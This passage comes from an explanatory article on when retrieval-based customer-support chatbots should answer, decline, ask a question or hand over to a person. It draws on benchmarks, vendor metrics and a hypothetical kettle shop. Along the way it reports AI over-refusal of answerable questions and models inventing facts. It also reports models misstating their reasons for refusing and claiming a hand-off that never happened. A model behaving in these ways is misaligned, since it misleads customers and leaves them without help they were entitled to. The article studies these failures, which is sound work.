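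The gate also checks for conflicting evidence by measuring how much the top chunks differ from one another. This seems like a poor test. Pellow's 14-day and 30-day return rules conflict but would have nearly identical vectors, while chunks about delivery and descaling would have very different vectors without contradicting each other.

Baidya tested the gate on 900 questions. The system should have answered a third of them, declined a third, and asked a clarifying question for the rest. The gate also used signs of vagueness in the question, and a separate call to a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether the passages were sufficient. It chose the right action for 38% of the questions, compared with 34% for a plain RAG system and 33% for choosing the same action every time. The gate declined only 13% of the questions it should have declined. Improving the search without adding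 a gate raised the rate of hallucinated answers from 42.7% to 51.7%, which fits the Minecraft finding that better search makes models decline less.

A router works from the question itself. It can send a request for help with a tax return straight to a polite refusal, before any search runs. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, give an idea of where this would help. Their software, UAEval4RAG, takes any knowledge base and generates six kinds of request that a bot can't or shouldn't fulfil:

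- requests that lack an essential detail, such as "Is a pet allowed?" without a place
- requests with a false assumption
- nonsense
- requests for a format the bot can't produce, such as a photo
- unsafe requests
- relevant requests whose answer is not in the knowledge base

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro were tested without a router on two collections of Wikipedia text. They replied acceptably to 77% to 97% of requests whose answer was absent from the text, and to 73% to 94% of those with a false assumption. For requests in an unsupported format the range was 16% to 90%, but a router could catch most of those from their wording alone. Requests that lacked a detail were the hardest, at 17% to 70%. To catch these, a router would need to know which details the articles depend on.

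A router also cannot recognise a coverage gap. It passes the question about gift cards because they are plainly Pellow's business, even though the knowledge base has no answer. A router can also block questions it should pass. It might turn away a customer who asks for a VAT receipt because the question mentions tax.

### Checking whether the passages are enough

After the search, the software can check whether the passages it found provide sufficient context to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For example, a passage that places Ali in Paris is not enough to name the country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it is enough.

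Software can apply this definition during a live conversation because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The answer that the passages support also doesn't have to be true, so Pellow's outdated Warranty article is sufficient context for a question about the warranty and will pass a sufficiency check.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand and tested how well models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of them, and a smaller, cheaper model matched 88%. Searching the passages for the known right answer matched 81%, but a live bot couldn't use this method because it wouldn't have the right answer beforehand.

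They then used Gemini to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets. In one of these, Musique, the passages come with the questions, yet 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context. Four models answered all of the questions, and passages often made them less willing to decline:

| Share of questions declined | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
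| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues argue against declining every question for which the context is insufficient, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passage supplied one missing link and the model's training supplied the rest, and sometimes the label was wrong. A shop would lose far fewer correct answers by declining, since a model can't fill in Pellow's rules from its training.

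Their method combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model turns the two into a risk score, and the system declines to answer if the score is above a cut-off that the owner can adjust. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. It made no difference for the smallest model on Musique.

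The method does little to prevent wrong answers when the context is sufficient. With sufficient context, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

### Measuring the model's confidence

If a model's stated confidence were accurate, an owner could compare it directly with k/(k + 1). In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to state their confidence along with their answers. More than 73% of the replies came with the highest confidence, but only 40% to 69% were correct. A 90% threshold on stated confidence would have let most of the mistakes through.

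Agreement between repeated attempts may be a better guide. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) proposes such a measure for systems that search several times while they reason. The system first answers normally. The method then returns to a random step and changes it, for instance by rewording the search query, or by having the model treat the passages found so far as unhelpful and search again. It can also have the model re-examine its final answer. The confidence score is the share of these altered runs that reach the original answer.

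Across five systems and three question sets, the score had an average AUROC of 82%, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. Using the score to decide when to decline improved results by about 5% over earlier methods. The extra runs cost money, but Soudani and colleagues needed only about three to match the results other methods got with ten.

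Varying the search helps when the first query happened to find a poor passage. It would not help with the Falmouth question, because every rewording leads back to the Returns article. The chatbot would promise a refund on every run, and the score would be 100%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, estimate confidence from the model's internal activations instead. Their system, SABER, has the model answer once from what it learned in training and once from the passages. Two small classifiers then use the activations to estimate the chance that each answer is right. If both estimates are below 0.5, the system declines. Zhu and colleagues score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, so this is the rule above with k = 1.

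In tests on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, SABER answered 58.5% to 65.0% of the questions, and 12.9% to 17.2% of those answers were wrong. The best method that relied on telling the model it could reply "I don't know" answered more questions on three of the four models, but 28.8% to 44.8% of its answers were wrong.

The difference between SABER and prompted methods matters more when wrong answers do more harm. With Llama 3.1 8B, SABER gave about 54 right and 11 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the best prompted method gave about 43 and 17. If k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4, SABER scores about 12 points and the prompted method about −26, which is worse than never answering. An owner who sets a high k could also raise SABER's cut-off.

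An owner needs access to a model's activations to use this method, which rules out most commercial models. The classifiers also need many questions with known answers for training. Zhu and colleagues had about 69,000 for each model, while Pellow has only five articles.

### Checking the finished answer

The software can also hold back a reply until another program has checked it against the passages. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) describe such a checker from their company, Deepchecks. It finds the text relevant to each statement and uses a small model to judge whether that text supports the statement. They report an F1 score of 0.83 for spotting unsupported claims. F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the checker would miss about one unsupported claim in six, and about one alarm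 in six would be false.

Small checkers are quick enough to run on every reply. Poey, Liu and Zhong compared several in *RAGulator*, using credit policies and sustainability reports from banking, and a small fine-tuned model did best. Such models have trouble when the evidence for one claim is spread across several passages. Yang and Huang (2026) address this in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* by grouping related pieces of text before the check.

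The owner still has to decide how much unsupported material to allow in an answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Korean regional policy from 245 reports. Its last step extracts the claims from the finished answer and compares each with the retrieved passages. In two versions, a fixed refusal replaces the answer if fewer than half of the claims are supported.

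A limit of one half is lenient, because a reply from Pellow's bot would pass even if it made two supported claims about the warranty and then invented a one-week repair time. Khoeurn and colleagues also audited 20 of the answers that were more complete than a plain system's, all from the version that never blocks a reply. About 10% of the claims contradicted a retrieved passage, mostly because the model had misread a table, and 14 of the 20 answers had at least one claim that the passages contradicted or did not support. The limit would have blocked few of these answers.

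A stricter limit would catch more. It would do nothing about the Falmouth refund, which the Returns article supports word for word.

### Training the decision into the model

Owners can also train the model itself to decline, as in Trust-Align and Abstain-R1. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of the open OLMo 2 models, one trained to imitate example replies and the other also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The second version correctly refused more often at every size, and 3.4 times as often at 7 billion parameters. Even so, the best of these models got only about 19% of the refusals right. Joren and colleagues added "I don't know" examples to a model's training, but the model still gave wrong answers more often than it declined.

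Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) detect unsupported statements from the model's internal state and use that signal in training. Earlier work mostly used such detectors after the model had written its answer.

Baidya trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between answering, asking and declining. It declined 58% of the questions it should have declined. The gate declined 13%, but Baidya tested it on a different set of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The trained model chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions in longer conversations. Baidya attributes the drop to a 512-token input limit, which cut off the earlier turns.

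One of its errors resembles a coverage gap in a shop's chatbot. The question was about Iceland's GDP, but the knowledge base had only other facts about Iceland, such as its location in the North Atlantic. The trained model found the name "Iceland" and chose to answer, and the part of the system that writes answers made up a figure.

### How much refusing costs

Owners may object that so many checks will make the bot useless. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o three prompts of increasing strictness. They used 600 requests that the system couldn't or shouldn't fulfil, and 500 answerable questions each from TriviaQA, which mostly needs one fact per question, and MuSiQue, which needs a chain of two to four.

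| Collection and prompt | Answerable: answered | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, default | 99.2% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| TriviaQA, stricter | 98.0% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| TriviaQA, strictest | 80.0% | 74.8% | 83.0% |
| MuSiQue, default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| MuSiQue, stricter | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| MuSiQue, strictest | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

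The objection holds for the strictest prompt, which cut correct answers on MuSiQue by two-thirds. It hardly applies to the middle prompt, which reduced correct answers by five points on MuSiQue and not at all on TriviaQA, while greatly improving the replies to unanswerable requests.

The strictest prompt didn't make the remaining answers more reliable either. On MuSiQue, about 62% of the answers given were correct with the default prompt, 75% with the stricter one and 64% with the strictest. If every other answer counts as wrong, the strictest prompt scores higher than the stricter one on the answerable questions only when k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 4.7. With a penalty that high, both prompts score below zero, so a bot shouldn't attempt such questions.

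Some models refuse far too often without any special prompt. Muhamed and colleagues took 100 questions that leading models answered correctly and had language models introduce flaws into the questions or passages, using 176 techniques. They removed a needed fact, for example, or added a second revenue figure that contradicted the first. In a third of the planned variants, the flaw was slight enough that a competent model should still answer, and in the rest it should refuse.

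GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Leading models that answered fewer questions they should have refused tended to make more unnecessary refusals (a correlation of −0.78). The answerable questions were designed to look suspicious, so customers' ordinary questions would probably cause fewer unnecessary refusals.

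The models also had to give the right reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% with several, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models refused, since refusing for the wrong reason counted as a failure. A missing fact was the easiest flaw to recognise, and the hardest was a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries.

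All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer Gemma 4 31B did well on both answerable and unanswerable Minecraft questions, so a bot can be careful without turning most customers away. A shop would have to test its own bot on questions that the articles answer, as well as on canary questions, to find out whether it does the same.

### Asking and answering in part

A flat refusal is often unnecessary. Baidya gives the example of someone who asks a legal chatbot, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The bot finds the right clause and replies that employees are entitled to it after two years of service, but the person has been in the job for only fourteen months. The user could have supplied this missing fact, so the bot should have asked. If the user can't supply the missing fact, such as how long a Pellow gift card lasts, the bot should decline.

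The scoring rule shows when the bot should ask a question before answering. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return my kettle?" and 80% of customers who ask this bought online, where the 30-day refund applies. If the bot answers straight away, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2k. If it first asks where the customer bought the kettle, it can answer the online customers correctly and decline the others, so its expected score is 0.8 minus a penalty for the extra step.

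With k = 4, answering straight away has a value of 0, so the bot should almost always ask. With k = 1 the value is 0.6, and asking is better only if the penalty for the nuisance is less than 0.2. Asking for a detail before giving the opening hours, for example, would only annoy the user.

Models are not yet good at judging when to ask for clarification. Asking was the weakest of the three actions for Baidya's trained model, which in one sample declined half of the questions it should have asked about. GPT-4o showed a similar weakness, scoring 17% on underspecified trivia requests, where asking for the missing detail counted as acceptable.

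For a question with several parts, the bot can answer what the articles cover and say what they leave out. It could tell the customer with the faulty kettle, "Your kettle is covered. Our help pages don't give repair times or say who pays the postage." Naming the gap correctly is difficult. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, "missing information" made up 25% of the models' responses, and the models often used it when the problem was an ambiguous question. A customer told that Pellow has no information about returns may give up, when the bot only needed to ask where the kettle came from.

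### Declining and then answering anyway

Some replies admit a gap and then give other information: "Our help pages don't mention gift cards, but you have 30 days from delivery." Unlike the partial answer about the faulty kettle, this reply answers no part of the question, and a customer may well remember only the 30 days.

Khoeurn and colleagues call such a reply a hedge and counted hedges separately from refusals and answers. They put 100 questions, ten of them unanswerable, to several versions of their system three times, with a 14-billion-parameter model writing the replies. They also tested a plain RAG system with an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text and otherwise give a fixed refusal. The totals over the three runs were:

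| System | 30 unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | 270 answerable: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 30 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 0 / 215 |
| MARO | 0 / 24 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 268 |
| MARO with the answer check | 18 / 12 / 0 | 27 / 14 / 229 |
| MARO with the answer check and a wider search | 24 / 6 / 0 | 21 / 13 / 236 |

MARO would look careful if its hedges counted as refusals, but reckless if they counted as answers. The plain system refused every question it should have refused, but also a fifth of those it could have answered. In 25 of those 55 mistaken refusals, the model had received at least one of the passages it needed, so the strict instruction was probably the cause. The other 30 followed search failures.

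If these rates held for Pellow's 800 covered and 200 uncovered questions, the plain system would wrongly turn away about 163 customers and never hedge. The last version would wrongly turn away about 62 and hedge with about 79, roughly half of them customers whose questions the articles cover. It would also give about 62 more full answers than the plain system. If all of those were right and every hedge misled someone, the last version would be better only for k below about 0.8. Some of the extra answers would be wrong, which lowers that limit, but some hedges would do no harm, which raises it. The estimate is rough because the figures for uncovered questions come from only ten test questions.

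The counts of hedges are also approximate. A fixed rule sorted the replies by key phrases and length, and it counted any reply that contained the refusal phrase and ran to 400 characters or more as a hedge. Long refusals could therefore be miscounted as hedges. The rule's results matched human reviewers' judgments on whether a reply was a refusal in 67 of 80 cases, but nobody checked how well it separated hedges from answers.

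### Handing over to a person

A hand-off changes the scoring rule, because declining no longer scores 0. If passing the customer to a colleague is worth d points, the bot should answer only when

p ≥ (k + d)/(k + 1)

Pellow's sample of 150 questions gives a rough value for d. Fifteen of them had no article, and staff knew the answer to nine of those. If we subtract a tenth of a point for the customer's wait, handing over such a question is worth about 0.5. With k = 4, the bot should then be 90% sure before it answers during office hours, compared with 80% at night, when nobody is available and a hand-off means filling in a form.

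Staff time limits how many questions the bot can hand over. At the rates in the table above, the plain system would refuse about 363 of the 1,000 questions Pellow gets each month, or 17 each working day for its two support people. The version with the answer check and wider search would refuse about 222, or 11 a day. If hand-offs pile up, customers wait longer, d falls, and the bot should go back to answering more questions itself.

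For questions like the one about the cracked kettle base, k is so large that the bot should hand over no matter how confident it appears. An owner can list these topics and have the router send questions about them to a person before the model writes anything.

The colleague who takes over needs the customer's question, any details the bot has already collected and the articles it found, or the customer will have to start again. Knowing which check stopped the bot would also help. The software can record that directly, which is safer than asking the model to explain, because models often misstate their reason for refusing. If the search found nothing relevant, someone may need to write an article. If the answer check rejected the reply, the article may be fine and the model at fault.

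The software, not the language model, should tell the customer about the hand-off, and only after it has created the request. The model can write "I've passed this to a colleague" when no request exists, and a customer who believes it will wait for a reply that nobody at Pellow knows to send.

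## How reliability is scored, and how the score changes the ranking

Adding such checks can make a bot look worse on accuracy, the most common score, because a refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

Suppose Pellow Kettles tries two bots on the same 1,000 questions. Bot A answers all of them and gets 900 right. Bot B answers 850, gets 833 right and declines the other 150.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
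|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 833 |
| Wrong | 100 | 17 |
| Declined | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| Accuracy when answering | 90% | 98% |
| Score with 4 points off for each wrong answer | 0.90 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.833 − 4 × 0.017 = 0.765 |

A's accuracy is almost seven points higher than B's. If the bots do equally well on the 850 questions that B answers, A is guessing on the other 150 and gets 67 right and 83 wrong. The 67 right answers raise A's accuracy, but there is no penalty for the 83 wrong ones. The score in the last row includes a penalty for each wrong answer, k, set at 4, and B is well ahead on that score.

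The bots tie when 0.90 − 0.10k = 0.833 − 0.017k, which gives k ≈ 0.8. B is therefore better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good, whatever exact penalty they choose.

B also has the higher accuracy when answering, but that score is a poor measure on its own. A bot that answered the ten easiest questions correctly and declined the other 990 would get 100%, but its penalty score would be only 0.01.

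### Three products and 18 missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* applied this penalty score to three commercial products: CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI's file search and Google's Gemini-based File Search. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set, collected one web page for each, and loaded all the pages into every product. They found that 18 of the pages lacked the answer, left those gaps in place, and used the 18 questions as canaries.

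Each product answered every question three times, for a total of 54 canary trials per product. A small model separated refusals from attempted answers. Three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash) then marked each attempt right or wrong without knowing which product had written it, and the majority decided. The judges were unanimous 98.9% of the time, probably because each question has one short answer.

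The penalty score counted any answer to a canary as wrong, even if it was true, because the product couldn't have found that answer in its documents.

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy when answering | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Canary trials answered | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Penalty score, k = 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
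| Penalty score, k = 2 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
| Penalty score, k = 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| Penalty score, k = 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

GPT-5.4 without any documents got 28.6% right and about 55% wrong, so all three products did much better than a bare model. The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in how they handled the canaries. Gemini answered 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were right because the facts were already in its model.

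Gemini is the most accurate, but OpenAI's product scores highest at every penalty, even k = 1. Gemini is second until k reaches about 5.6 and last after that. No penalty would put CustomGPT.ai first, because it gave fewer right answers than OpenAI's product and slightly more penalised answers (2.4% of the total, against 2.1%). At k = 4, OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai is statistically significant, and its lead over Gemini falls just short of significance. The gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could be due to chance.

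CustomGPT.ai scored low because of over-refusal. It declined 289 times on questions that the pages answered, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no source. Gemini's search attached passages to practically every request, and Gemini answered practically all of them. A product seems more likely to decline if its search can return nothing, as it can with a minimum similarity score.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

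All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They published every request, answer and judge's vote, so anyone can recompute the scores. Their product came last at the penalty they chose. But they also chose which results to emphasise, and they gave the most prominence to the canary rate, on which their product did best.

CustomGPT.ai's lead over OpenAI's product is not statistically meaningful, since it rests on three canaries against four out of 18. Asking the same 18 questions three times does not produce 54 independent trials, because a product usually treats a question the same way each time. With n = 18, the Wilson interval for CustomGPT.ai's rate runs from about 6% to 39%. Gemini's interval is still above 80%, so the difference between Gemini and the other two remains clear.

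The prompts differed too. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to answer from the documents and gave them wording for a refusal. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request, and the researchers noticed the difference only after the run. Nobody knows how CustomGPT.ai would have scored with the same prompt, though the extra instruction might have made it refuse even more. The difference doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini had the instruction and still declined only one canary trial. Gemini was also running a smaller, faster model, because Google's limit of 250 requests a day ruled out the larger one.

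The biggest problem for a support team is that the questions were public trivia, and only 1.8% of them had no answer in the documents. Pellow's articles don't cover about 20% of questions. The table therefore applies each product's rates to 800 covered and 200 uncovered questions. It assumes that every answer to an uncovered question is wrong, because no model learned Pellow's rules in training.

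| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 771 | 58 | 171 | 0.54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 704 | 51 | 245 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 780 | 215 | 5 | −0.08 |

Gemini would still have the highest accuracy, at 78%, while giving nearly four times as many wrong answers as OpenAI's product. These figures may understate Gemini's reliability, because a model that answers trivia from its training might be more likely to decline a question about a shop its training didn't cover. The researchers expect that the same habit would instead lead to invented answers about private documents, but they didn't test this.

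### What a dashboard counts as a success

Few owners see a penalty score. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists deflection rate, resolution rate and a customer-experience score as the three main measures on Fin's report. Answer rate, the share of conversations in which the bot gives an answer, appears further down. Bot A's answer rate is 100% and Bot B's is 85%, so this measure rewards guessing even more than accuracy does.

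Groundedness comes closer to what an owner wants to know. CoSupport AI's *How to measure and control AI hallucinations in customer support* suggests measuring it automatically with the faithfulness score, which penalized honest refusals in Mohammadi's pilot. Even a perfect faithfulness score wouldn't rule out a case like the Falmouth refund.

Deflection and containment count the customers who never reach a member of staff, including those who gave up. Fini's *Resolution rate*, a glossary from a company that sells support bots, notes that under containment a silent abandonment "scores as a win". In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) makes the same complaint about bots that owners judge mainly by how many conversations never reach an employee.

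Vendors define resolution differently, although it sounds stricter. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation is resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom therefore counts and charges for a conversation that a frustrated customer simply leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer over. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. It charges nothing when Fin replies that it has no answer, or when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't respond.

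These rules protect the owner from paying for refusals, but they can count a wrong answer as a success. Suppose half the customers who get a wrong answer leave without complaining. Bot A is then credited with resolving 950 of the 1,000 conversations, and Bot B with about 842. Bot A, which guesses, now leads by 11 points, compared with seven on accuracy, and Pellow pays about $107 more for it.

Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved when it ends without a hand-off to a person, and tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Intercom's report also separates confirmed from assumed resolutions. The confirmed rate is safer to watch, though it is probably too low, since many satisfied customers close the window without confirming.

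The formula can also change while the bot stays the same. Until May 2026, Zendesk, another customer-service software company, counted only "verified" resolutions in its automated resolution rate, meaning those with extra signals that the outcome was satisfactory. It then added "contained" resolutions, which the bot handled without a person or any follow-up (Zendesk, 2026). If 40 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60%. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions. It also applied the new categories to up to two years of old conversations, so the change doesn't appear as a jump in the owner's chart.

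Zendesk's marketing page *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it* defines a resolution as a problem the bot has handled completely and answered accurately. The company's technical definition is less strict. For chat, *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the reply was relevant, which the Falmouth refund reply was.

### Checking the dashboard against the transcripts

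*AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, a buyer's guide from Intercom's Fin, puts the gap between deflection and true resolution at up to 20 to 30 percentage points but gives no data for that figure. It also advises scrutinising any resolution rate above 86%, and lists Fin's own rate as averaging 76% and reaching 93%.

*When Your AI Support Tool Isn’t Actually Supporting Your Customers* describes an audit of Intercom's Fin by one of its customers, Gil Chan. He runs CraftedStays, a small company that makes booking websites for property managers. Over 60 days to January 2026, Fin's dashboard showed a resolution rate of 84.5% and 14 escalations. Chan then had Claude read the transcripts of all 270 conversations from that period. By Claude's count, Fin had handled only 11.5% correctly without a person, and people had taken over 183.

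The two percentages aren't comparable because they have different denominators. The dashboard's 84.5% is 87 of the 103 conversations in which it recorded Fin as involved, while Chan's figure is about 31 of all 270. Dividing the 31 by 103 gives about 30%, which is fairer to Fin but still far below 84.5%.

In Chan's audit, Claude found 177 conversations in which a person had corrected Fin, but the count of conversations involving Fin was only 103, so at least one of the counts is wrong. Chan doesn't report checking Claude's labels by hand. Intercom's rules do explain some of the gap, because a conversation still counts as resolved if Fin has answered and a colleague steps in without being asked. The audit also led Chan to draft 30 new articles, which suggests that many of the failures were coverage gaps.

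Customer ratings aren't enough to establish a chatbot's reliability, because few customers leave one. The 76.2% experience score on Chan's dashboard was based on 21 ratings. Stoianov and colleagues received satisfaction ratings for only 9% to 10% of conversations in their bank trial.

A more useful measure would separate the bot's mistakes from gaps in the owner's knowledge base. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) proposes asking whether the bot completed every valid request in a conversation and, if not, what stopped it. Each conversation is assigned one of seven end states, including model failure, a gap in the business's knowledge, and both together. The owner can use these to calculate one rate for the model and another for coverage. Conversations that the bot handled well but the customer left unfinished have their own state,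 so leaving early doesn't automatically count as a success or a failure.

### Where "zero hallucinations" comes from

Some vendors advertise no errors of this kind. In a guide to preventing hallucinations, Ijaz (2026) reports that BQE Software, which makes business software for architects and engineers, had zero hallucinations across 180,000 support questions with CustomGPT.ai. Ijaz lists this among the measured results and describes CustomGPT.ai as the only tool in the comparison with such a result.

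Ijaz cites CustomGPT.ai's own case study, *How BQE Software Achieved an 86% AI Resolution Rate*. In it, 180,000 is the number of questions the assistants answered, and 86% is the share of queries that did not go on to a person. The case study includes no count of wrong or unsupported answers and doesn't describe anyone looking for them. "Zero hallucinations" appears only in the list of frequently asked questions at the end, where it describes assistants that draw on BQE's documentation. The results table has no figure for hallucinations, only the statement that answers are "source-grounded". Ijaz combines the number of questions with a description of the assistants' design.

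The company's *Customer Results* page also gives a hallucination rate of 0%, which it attributes to its "Anti-Hallucination Engine", with no sample or method. *Anti-hallucination Benchmark Confirms CustomGPT.ai’s Continued Leadership in Generative AI Answer Accuracy* (2024) reports a rate 10 percent lower than an OpenAI product's on 945 questions, which is still above zero. In the company's 2026 comparison, 2.5% of its answers were wrong. At that rate, 180,000 answers would include about 4,500 wrong ones. Trivia questions are a poor guide to how the chatbot handles BQE's questions, but a true rate of zero would be very surprising.

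A vendor can also report zero hallucinations by defining the term narrowly. Fini reports 98% accuracy with zero hallucinations over more than 2 million queries. If the accuracy figure covers all those queries, about 40,000 replies were inaccurate and none of them counted as a hallucination. Both figures could be correct if, for example, the bot was repeating outdated articles.

Fortune (2024) reported that Fin 2, Intercom's chatbot, had an average resolution rate of 51% and an answer accuracy of 99.9%, but did not explain how Intercom measured accuracy. The accuracy figure is higher than the 95% to 99% that Intercom's own buyers' guide gives for leading bots.

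Reviewers have to check many answers to establish that an error rate is very low. If they check n answers and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. They would therefore need to check 300 answers without finding an error to support a claim of "under 1%", and 3,000 to support "under 0.1%".

The Texas attorney general took up one such claim in 2024. Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises patients' records for hospitals. The product differs from a knowledge-base chatbot, but its advertising was similar. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. The two figures are equal. Supporting them would have required checking about 300,000 summaries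 and finding no such errors.

The Texas attorney general's office alleged that Pieces's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that the case rested on the state's ordinary consumer-protection law against misleading trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but accepted several obligations. CoSupport AI, itself a vendor, gives owners the more realistic advice to plan for an error rate above zero.

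### A test an owner can run

Intercom's buyers' guide recommends 50 to 100 questions with known answers, an audit of at least 200 replies, and some questions that the articles don't cover. That is a good start, but the results need to stay apart. A bot that does well on covered questions can hide its guesses on the others in a single average, as Gemini's accuracy did. Pellow could use four groups:

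| Group | Example | What passes | Failures to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | "My kettle came last week and I haven't used it. Can I send it back?" | Yes, for a full refund | Wrong answers, and separately refusals |
| Uncovered | "How long does a gift card last?" | Declining or handing over | Any answer, even a true one, and any denial that gift cards exist |
| Partly covered | "My kettle has a fault. Is it covered, and who pays the postage?" | Answering the first part and admitting that the articles don't cover the second | An invented postage rule, or a refusal of the whole question |
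| Mismatched | "Can I return a sale kettle I bought in your shop?" | Declining or handing over | A promise of a refund |

The best questions are ones customers actually typed, with their typing errors and background details left in. For the uncovered group, someone has to search the articles by hand to confirm that the answer is missing. Mismatched questions are harder to collect, but the owner can go through each rule in the articles and ask which customers it doesn't apply to.

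Pellow could borrow a marking method from Stoianov and colleagues. Their assessors first had to pass an exam on examples with agreed answers, then reviewed a random sample of conversations without knowing which version of the bot had written the replies or how the automatic judge had scored them. An error counted as critical only if the assessors reached a consensus, and the bot had to stay under a 5% limit. Pellow's two support people could do much the same with a shuffled list of replies.

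If software marks the answers, someone should check how it scores refusals. In the trial runs for the three-product comparison, the program that recognised refusals was failing without reporting an error, and its fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer.

The number of questions depends on the difference the owner wants to detect. To tell a bot with an error rate p₁ from one with p₂, each bot needs about

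n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference between equally good bots to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. For 2% and 5%, this is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 questions per bot. If both bots answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, the number can fall to as few as 260 or so.

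The 100 questions at the top of Intercom's range are too few to tell these two bots apart reliably. With 100 questions each, the bot with the 5% rate would do as well as or better than the one with the 2% rate about one time in six. Asking each question several times doesn't help much, because repeats of the same question aren't independent tests, just as repeating the 18 canaries didn't produce 54 independent tests.

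An owner with only one bot can test it against an error limit instead. Pellow could ask it 260 covered questions and accept it if no more than seven answers are wrong. A bot with a true error rate of 5% would pass less than one time in 20, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time.

The other groups can be smaller if the owner is looking for large differences, which probably exist, given the products' canary rates of 17% and 98%. About 40 uncovered questions per bot are enough to tell a bot that answers 20% of them from one that answers 50%. With 40 questions in each of the three smaller groups, Pellow's test comes to 380 questions. If the bot passes all 40 mismatched questions, its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 7%.

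## What customer-service simulations and live services show

Pellow's test scores one reply at a time, but customers often need help with several steps. Someone with a faulty kettle may have to prove the purchase, find out what the warranty covers, choose between a repair and a replacement, and get a postage label. If the bot handles each of these four steps correctly 95% of the time, about 81% of customers will get through all of them. If it can also change orders or accounts, a mistake could alter them wrongly as well as mislead the customer.

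The most detailed evidence on longer jobs like this comes from a simulated bank. Among live services, the British government's GOV.UK Chat has an unusually full public record, but it only answers questions.

### A simulated bank

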